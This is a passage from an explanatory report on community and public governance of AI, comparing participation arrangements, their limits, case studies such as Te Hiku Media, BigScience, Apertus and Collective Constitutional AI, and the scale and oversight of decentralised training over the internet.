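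A community can also lose control through a resource it doesn't own. Garrido-Merchán argues that a commons lasts only if it covers several resources, such as data, models and computing power. A cooperative might collect excellent data but have to rent computers from a company, which could demand favourable terms or refuse service. A community would therefore need far more money to govern frontier AI than to govern only its data.

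### How much power each arrangement grants

"Community governance" can mean anything from a questionnaire to ownership. The table compares arrangements by what participants can do and what limits them.

| Arrangement | Example | What participants can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | In 2023 Anthropic had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude | Give opinions | The company picks the questions and can ignore the answers |
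| Citizens' assembly or stakeholder council | Belgium has a permanent citizens' council, and Meta has tried assemblies | Study an issue and recommend a decision | The results may not be binding |
| Board seats | German companies have worker representatives | Vote on the company's main decisions | Other directors can outvote a minority |
| Ownership | Ginkgo Bioworks gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes | Elect directors | Owners may care most about the value of their shares |
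| Golden share | An outside body holds one special share | Block specific breaches of the company's mission | It can stop a decision but can't make one |
| Right to contest decisions | Lawsuits, audits and complaints to a watchdog | Demand evidence and challenge a decision | A judge or regulator decides, often after the harm |
| Co-governance with the state | Residents of Porto Alegre, Brazil, helped to set the city's budget | Set priorities, help decide and check the results | Elected officials share the power |

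The power of a board seat depends on how the other members vote. On a board of seven, one public representative decides the result only when the other six split evenly. If each of those six were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, this would happen 31 percent of the time. If four of them always voted with the founders, the public representative would never decide the result.

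The Collective Intelligence Project wants AI workers to have more say because they understand the technology and often care about its effects. It also warns that they may stand to make a lot of money and can't be relied on to act for the public. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI's staff helped to overturn the nonprofit board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Employee ownership could therefore add to the pressure for fast releases.

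A purpose trust can own a company permanently for a stated aim, as one does with the clothing company Patagonia. The Collective Intelligence Project says companies usually need positive cash flow to raise money under such a structure, which is difficult for a developer with huge computing bills. Investors also tend to resist giving up control once they have it. The craft marketplace Etsy dropped its public-benefit plans under investor pressure.

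Cohen and Suzor focus on the right to contest decisions. For this to work, people must be able to organise, several semi-independent bodies must be able to check one another, and the developer must not be the only source of information about its AI. Possible measures include audits by firms that sell the developer no other services, public databases of incidents, and a right to request documents. These measures don't require anyone to decide in advance who belongs to the community, because a new group can object when a system starts to affect it.

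Existing laws make it difficult for communities to contest AI companies' decisions. A court may require each person to prove a specific injury, so a group often can't sue over a harm that is spread thinly across many people or hasn't happened yet. Winning a case after a catastrophe would also be of little use, so a right to contest would need to cover decisions made before a system is released to be effective against the worst risks.

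Co-governance gives people a continuing share in public decisions. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* sets three conditions for it: people hold some decision-making authority, they can help set the agenda, and they meet regularly over months or years. Porto Alegre's budgeting system met all three. Residents helped decide how to spend more than 10 percent of the city's budget, and their groups then monitored the results. According to the chapter, the system reduced corruption and the misuse of public money for political purposes.

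The chapter's examples from AI are much weaker. One is a US government request for comments on open models, which drew 332 responses and influenced the final report. Commenters could submit evidence, but they had no decision-making authority, so this was consultation by the chapter's own definition. Porto Alegre also had a budget and a city government that could carry out its residents' choices. No public body has equivalent control over frontier AI worldwide.

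### Participation without power

Companies can use public consultation to look accountable while still making every important decision themselves. Cohen and Suzor trace this criticism to the planner Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that powerful people could use participation to claim they had considered all sides while changing nothing. Cohen and Suzor also cite Sloane and colleagues (2020) and a 2022 paper on participatory AI by Abeba Birhane and others to support the view that companies have little incentive to respond to the public when they control the process.

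Interviews with people who work in AI give this objection some support. Companies tend to ask for quick opinions on narrow questions, often about one part of a product such as its interface. They seldom ask the public whether to build the product. A company might invite 1,000 people to discuss how politely a chatbot should refuse a request, then decide alone whether to train a model ten times as powerful.

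Companies can also remove advisers they find inconvenient. Google closed an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult it about plans for armed drones in schools. When Reddit's volunteer moderators shut down parts of the site in protest, the company took away some moderators' powers.

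Supporters mainly reply that participants should have rights a company can't withdraw. For example, a contract could make an assembly's decisions binding, or a law could protect safety auditors from dismissal. This answers the objection when participants control something the company needs, such as permission to release a model. The objection still applies to ordinary consultation, which may improve a product but leaves the company with the same power. Most companies won't give up important powers voluntarily, so supporters would usually need help from lawmakers or investors.

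### Who counts, and who has the time

Te Hiku Media serves a recognisable community, but Claude or ChatGPT could affect almost everyone. Cohen and Suzor point out that the boundaries of the affected community keep changing as people find new uses for a model. Anthropic's 1,000 participants all lived in the United States, although people in many other countries use Claude. People who haven't been born yet may also be affected, but they can't vote in an election held today.

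Two of the main arguments for community governance conflict over how large the deciding group should be. The argument that affected people have a right to decide favours a very large group, perhaps the whole world, while the argument from local knowledge favours small groups that understand their own circumstances. One possible answer is to let local groups decide how schools or clinics use AI and have a much larger body govern the development of dangerous models.

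Participants may also be unrepresentative. About 14,000 of Porto Alegre's 1.3 million residents, roughly 1 percent, took part in its budget process each year. Studies of online participation in Madrid and Taiwan found that well-organised groups could have outsized influence. Choosing people at random, as for a jury, makes it harder for one group to dominate. This works reasonably well for a city, but the organisers still have to decide whose names go into the draw.

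Even a perfectly representative vote can harm a minority. Some technology companies have looked to quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel. One vote takes one credit, two take four, and ten take 100. Suppose 90 people mildly want a feature and spend one credit each, while ten people it would hurt spend 100 each. The minority wins 100 votes to 90. But if each person in the majority spends four credits, the majority wins with 180 votes. Cohen and Suzor conclude that the method can't restrain a majority that feels strongly, so minorities still need legal rights.

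Collective decisions also take time. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers on a Saturday, nobody can wait for an assembly that meets once a month. A community can handle such emergencies by letting one officer shut the model down at once and requiring a vote to restart it.

Slowness is a harder problem for a developer in a race, because rivals can move ahead while it discusses a release. The extra discussion may make the release safer, but a slow, community-run developer at the frontier would need rivals to slow down too, or would have to accept losing the lead.

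Expertise is also scarce, and much of it belongs to the companies a community would be trying to control. Cohen and Suzor list lack of technical knowledge and money among the common barriers for civil society groups. Organisations can pool their resources and hire specialists. Other industries have similar problems. Financial auditors rely partly on a company's internal records, and some regulators use banks' own models to test whether the banks could survive a crisis.

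These arrangements answer part of the objection. Ordinary people can decide whether a 1 percent chance of disaster is acceptable without knowing how to train a model. But they need to trust the estimate, and experts may disagree about whether the chance is 1 percent or 10. A community whose only experts work for the developer would have little protection against a misleading figure. Paying independent specialists helps, although some details of a dangerous model would still have to stay secret from most voters.

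### Harm to people outside the community

A community can impose risks on outsiders just as a company can. For example, a cooperative with one million members might stand to gain $100 million by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but if it fell equally on eight billion people, the members' share would be only $1.25 million, so members voting in their own interest would approve the release.

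If the community grew to more than 80 million people and the total gain stayed the same, members' own expected losses would exceed $100 million. This is an argument for having large, inclusive institutions make decisions that carry catastrophic risk, but not for letting small community groups make them alone.

Supporters can reply that people don't vote purely from self-interest. If the cooperative's members cared even 1 percent as much about a stranger's loss as about their own, they would narrowly reject this release. Community members may also be freer than company directors to act on such concerns, since directors often have duties to investors. This reply is strong, but it depends on members believing that the risk exists. Members who care about outsiders could still endanger them if they are convinced that their model is safe.

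Many independent communities would also make the unilateralist's curse worse. Spreading control widely makes it harder for one person to seize power through AI, but gives more people the chance to make an irreversible decision.

Penalties may restrain a community less than a large company. A cooperative with $5 million in assets could pay for at most 0.5 percent of $1 billion in damage. If a model could cause damage on that scale, someone would need to check it before release.

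The most convincing reply is Ostrom's principle of several layers of governance. A community could make most decisions about its own AI, while a national or international body limited the risks it could impose on others. The larger body would need enough power to forbid a release that every member of the community wanted, and people outside the community would need a say in how it used that power.

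## What community-run and public projects have achieved

Few community-run or public AI projects have yet needed a larger body to restrain them, because most have built specialised tools or models well behind the frontier. The table compares four of these projects.

| | Te Hiku Media | Masakhane | BigScience | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decisions | A Māori broadcaster, with the support of elders | Volunteer researchers, many of whom speak the languages they study | Working groups of volunteer researchers | Researchers at two universities and a national computing centre |
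| Money and computing power | Government grants and a half-price computer | Mostly volunteers' time | Supercomputer time worth about €3 million | Switzerland's public supercomputer |
| What they built | Speech recognition for te reo | Datasets and translation models for African languages | BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters | General models with 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Safety work | Limits on how the recordings may be used | Speakers check translations | Ethical charter, bias tests and a licence that forbids harmful uses | Openly documented data that respect copyright |
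| Did it last? | Yes, since 2017 | Yes, since 2019 | The collective finished in 2022, but BLOOM is still available | Released in 2025, with version 2.0 planned for 2027 |

### Speech and translation

By 2017 Te Hiku Media had digitised thousands of hours of old broadcasts in te reo Māori, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Software could transcribe them only if it was trained on recordings paired with the exact words spoken, and hardly any such recordings existed.

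Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It then needed younger people and learners too, so it ran a public campaign. Kostakis and Tympas report that it collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days. The participants read more than 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That averages about 80 phrases, or seven and a half minutes of speech, per person.

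The resulting software was 92 percent accurate and outperformed similar attempts by major international technology companies, according to Time magazine, as cited in the Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science*. If the figure measures word accuracy, the software gets about one word in twelve wrong. That is accurate enough to make an archive searchable, but some errors would still need correcting.

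Te Hiku's licence allows it to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori people. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku's own account of the work, connects this with kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. A trusted organisation looks after the recordings for everyone, rather than giving each of the 2,500 speakers a vote. This arrangement meets Ostrom's condition of clear boundaries because Te Hiku knows who has the data.

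The project still depends on outside funding. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku and its partner, Dragonfly Data Science, NZ$13 million over seven years, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019). Seven years from that award is late 2026, so the project will need new funding to continue on the same scale.

Masakhane is a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons* describes the network's central idea as letting a language's speakers guide how AI systems represent it. In 2020 its members reported translation results for more than 30 languages, with human checks for about a third of them. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. Speakers can still notice problems that an automatic score would probably miss, such as a translation that is grammatical but rude.

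Unlike Te Hiku, Masakhane makes all its work open, so a company can build a product on its datasets without giving anything back. CIVICUS also notes that such projects often lack stable funding. The Mozilla Data Collective, described in the Open Source Initiative's *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, offers one way to share data without giving up control. Contributors choose who may use their data, for what purpose and on what terms.

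### General-purpose models on public computers

BigScience showed in 2022 that a large group of volunteers could build a general-purpose model. Its working groups divided decisions about data, design, testing, ethics and the licence, and speakers of many languages helped choose the training texts. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer.

BLOOM had slightly more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3, but later that year it scored below that two-year-old model in Stanford's broad comparison of models on English tests. One likely reason is that BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens of text per parameter. Dividing the training among 46 languages probably also lowered its English scores, though serving those languages was one of the project's goals.

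Apertus received far more training. The 70-billion-parameter version learned from 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. About 40 percent of the data was text in languages other than English, and *Apertus* (2026), the project's research paper, counts about 1,800 languages. The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), the Swiss computing centre that helps to run the project, it can work with images and sound as well as text, reasons better and follows instructions more closely.

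After a year, developers had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside organisations or projects using it. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office that it didn't want to send to a commercial service.

Apertus's main weakness is performance. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the largest original model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, had not used it in any client project. Liip found version 1.5 more useful and more likely to indicate when it lacked information, but still too prone to adding claims that its sources didn't support.

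Federico Magnolfi, whose company works extensively with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The best company-built open-weight models trail those American models by several months, so publishing the weights can't explain most of the gap. Having less money and computing power must explain much of it. Full openness may widen it, because developers who document all their data and respect copyright have to leave out some useful text.

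An American project, Marin, is trying to bring fully open development closer to the frontier. The nonprofit Open Athena employs all of its full-time engineers. In September 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for any given token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the first stage of training should end on 1 December.

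Anyone can follow Marin's training live. Marin also publishes its code and data recipe, and it predicted its model's score on a standard test in advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, companies find it hard to cooperate when they can't see how fast their rivals are moving, and this kind of openness would remove that problem. But Marin has few secrets to protect because it isn't competing for customers.

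Marin's computing power is a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori. Nothing suggests that the gift gives them control over the model. Still, the next run of that size will need another donor or a public budget. Many open projects also rely on tools made by large companies, such as Meta's PyTorch and Microsoft's GitHub.

### Public rules for Claude

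In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write the rules for a company's model, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training Claude with a "constitution", a list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then picks which of two answers fits them better. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

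The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans who resembled the country's adult population in age, gender, income and region. On Polis, a website for large group discussions, participants could vote on other people's suggested rules and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported, which made it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one.

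Anthropic's staff still had a good deal of influence. They wrote some of the opening statements, helped remove irrelevant or unworkable ones, and turned the popular ones into principles a model could use. About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

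Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including age, race and disability. In a typical question, a grandfather and grandson try to order a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them is bad with technology. The story doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

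The experiment shows that a company can use public input without making its model less capable. It doesn't show that public participation caused the lower bias, because Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by writing similar principles themselves. It also covered only how a model should answer, not whether to build or release one.

Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The public's contribution had a small effect on a real product, but Anthropic kept the power to decide what to use.

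### Training a model over the internet

Communities without a supercomputer or a rich donor could try to combine the computers they already have. The main difficulty is communication, because in ordinary training the chips in a data centre constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters over very fast cables. Training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way at a typical home upload speed would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

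Most training over the internet gets around this by communicating less often. Each group trains its own copy of the model on different text. After many steps, the groups exchange and average their changes, and all continue from the same updated model. In an early experiment with this method, called DiLoCo, groups could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

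The groups can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the software divided most of the model's changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 12 bits for its position and 2 bits for a rough value, or 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block at the usual 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each group saved the changes it hadn't sent and added them to later rounds, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

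With this method, groups trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, the chips worked for about 38 minutes and then spent more than eight minutes communicating.

Covenant-72B also let people join without permission, so someone could send useless changes to collect a reward. A program called a validator tested samples of the changes to see whether they improved the model. To catch people who had copied somebody else's work, it also compared how much a participant's changes improved the model on their assigned text and on other text.

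Participants did not need permission to join, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes them as anonymous people on home internet connections. But not everybody could take part, because the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round.

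A training run in June 2026 came closer to mass participation. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different chips, some of them in gaming computers. Pluralis's method splits one model among many machines, so none has to hold all of it.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

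Parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of a training run, because a large model trained briefly can take less computing power than a small one trained on a great deal of text. 0G Labs (2026) relied on parameter count when it disputed Covenant-72B's record in a press release, on the grounds that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters eight months earlier.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

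operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For models like Marin's, the formula includes only the parameters used to process each token. The table shows the results in septillions of operations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). The last column is based on an assumed total of 500 septillion operations for Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of 2025.

| Model | Where training took place | Operations, in septillions | How many times more Grok 4 used |
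|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Over the internet, approved participants | 0.06 | 8,300 |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | Over the internet, approved participants | 0.29 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet, open participation | 0.48 | 1,050 |
| BLOOM | French supercomputer | 0.39 | 1,300 |
| Marin 535B, as planned | Donated computing power | 2.5 | 200 |
| Apertus 70B, version 1.0 | Swiss supercomputer | 6.3 | 80 |

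Covenant-72B, the largest model in the table trained over the internet, used only slightly more computing power than BLOOM had four years earlier. Apertus used 13 times as much as Covenant-72B. So far, persuading a government to share its supercomputer has worked better for communities that want a capable general model than combining privately owned machines.

Covenant-72B performed respectably for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing among four answers. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and trailed the best models even then.

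In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that projects training models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts it will happen that soon. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, which studied proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model like GPT-4 in about 100 days. Matching today's frontier would take a network closer in scale to Bitcoin's, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion.

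Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly projects that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing power as a single data centre.

The companies that led decentralised training haven't relied on it for everything since. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 centrally. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would use its network to adapt a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. This is a sensible way to get a better model cheaply, but it leaves the most expensive step, and the decisions that go with it, to a large company.

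### Oversight that relies on large data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI depend on governments being able to find the computers that train the most powerful models. Large data centres are easy to find because they need so many chips and so much electricity, and only a few companies own them.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that could complicate this: a large company could divide one training run among several of its own data centres, or a community could train a model over the internet. The company's sites would still be huge. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a run across a dozen sites with a combined demand of 10 gigawatts, about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Inspectors could easily find sites that large, but they would need to add up the computing power across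 all of them.

Training over the internet is harder to monitor because no single site has to be large. The networks are currently about a thousand times too small to build a frontier model in secret, but rules enforced through large data centres can't cover smaller models trained this way, and the size of model they miss will grow as the networks do.

This could become a problem well before internet training reaches the frontier, because reaching a fixed level of capability takes less computing power over time. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 1,000 times the computing power of the largest internet run today, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. Internet runs would reach that ability in about 20 months if they kept growing 20-fold a year, or in about two and a half years if they grew only fivefold a year.

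Communities can also improve a finished model without repeating its main training. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Hundreds of computers generated answers to problems, and the training software adjusted the model to make successful answers more likely. The computers could do most of this work separately, so slow connections mattered less. A regulator that monitored only very large initial training runs would miss this later training.

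Governments could still intervene at some points in training done over the internet. Covenant-72B depended on a validator to choose contributions, on Cloudflare to store the files participants exchanged, and on people who owned a lot of scarce hardware. Governments could require chip sellers and hosting companies to report large users. These controls would be weaker than inspecting one building, and people could move to other services, but spreading training across many places doesn't by itself hide it.

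Spreading training across many computers does not settle who is in charge. In April 2026 the company behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor, the network that had coordinated the training. The company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over the whole system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). That is one side of a dispute. BlockEden.xyz reports that other participants used the published code to restart the parts of the network Dare's company had run. The open code helped the network survive the loss of its main developer, whether or not Dare was right about who controlled it.

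### What the cases say about safer frontier development

Te Hiku is the best evidence for community control. The community knew what it needed and could judge the results, and people trusted it with recordings of their voices. The licence also addressed the risk that mattered most to them, losing control of their language data. Masakhane and Apertus show that researchers can produce useful tools without trying to maximise profit, including for languages that commercial developers neglect.

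None of these cases tests whether community control makes frontier development safer. Te Hiku and Masakhane aren't in the frontier race, and BigScience never had to choose between safety and keeping a place in it. A test would require a community with real power over a developer at or near the frontier, and researchers would have to compare that developer's safety effort with that of similar developers.

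Apertus might have come closest to testing the prediction that a cautious public developer would lead private companies to slow down. But one of its leaders, Imanol Schlag, told CSCS that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

The safety work in these projects suited what they were building. Checking translations and protecting recordings are useful, but a community doesn't learn from them how to decide whether a model is too good at hacking to release. Collective Constitutional AI involved a frontier company, but its participants couldn't delay a model or demand more tests.

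The internet training projects give some reason for doubt. The main text of Lidin and colleagues' paper includes no tests for dangerous abilities, although the weights are public. That may be reasonable for a model at about the level of Llama 2, but it would be reckless for one near the frontier. The competition over who has trained the largest model also looks much like the competition between companies, and spreading the work among many owners did not remove the financial reasons to hurry. After Dare's company left, the remaining participants planned a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to such networks, pointed out that the run would coincide with a regulator's review of an investment fund tied to Bittensor's currency.

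Community governance could be tested directly without building a new frontier laboratory. A company could give an assembly of randomly chosen people, advised by independent experts, a binding vote on whether one of its models was ready for release. Researchers could then compare that release with the company's others on time spent testing, problems found and safeguards added. This would show only what happens when one company shares a decision, so researchers would also need to study how its rivals responded to learn whether it slowed the race.
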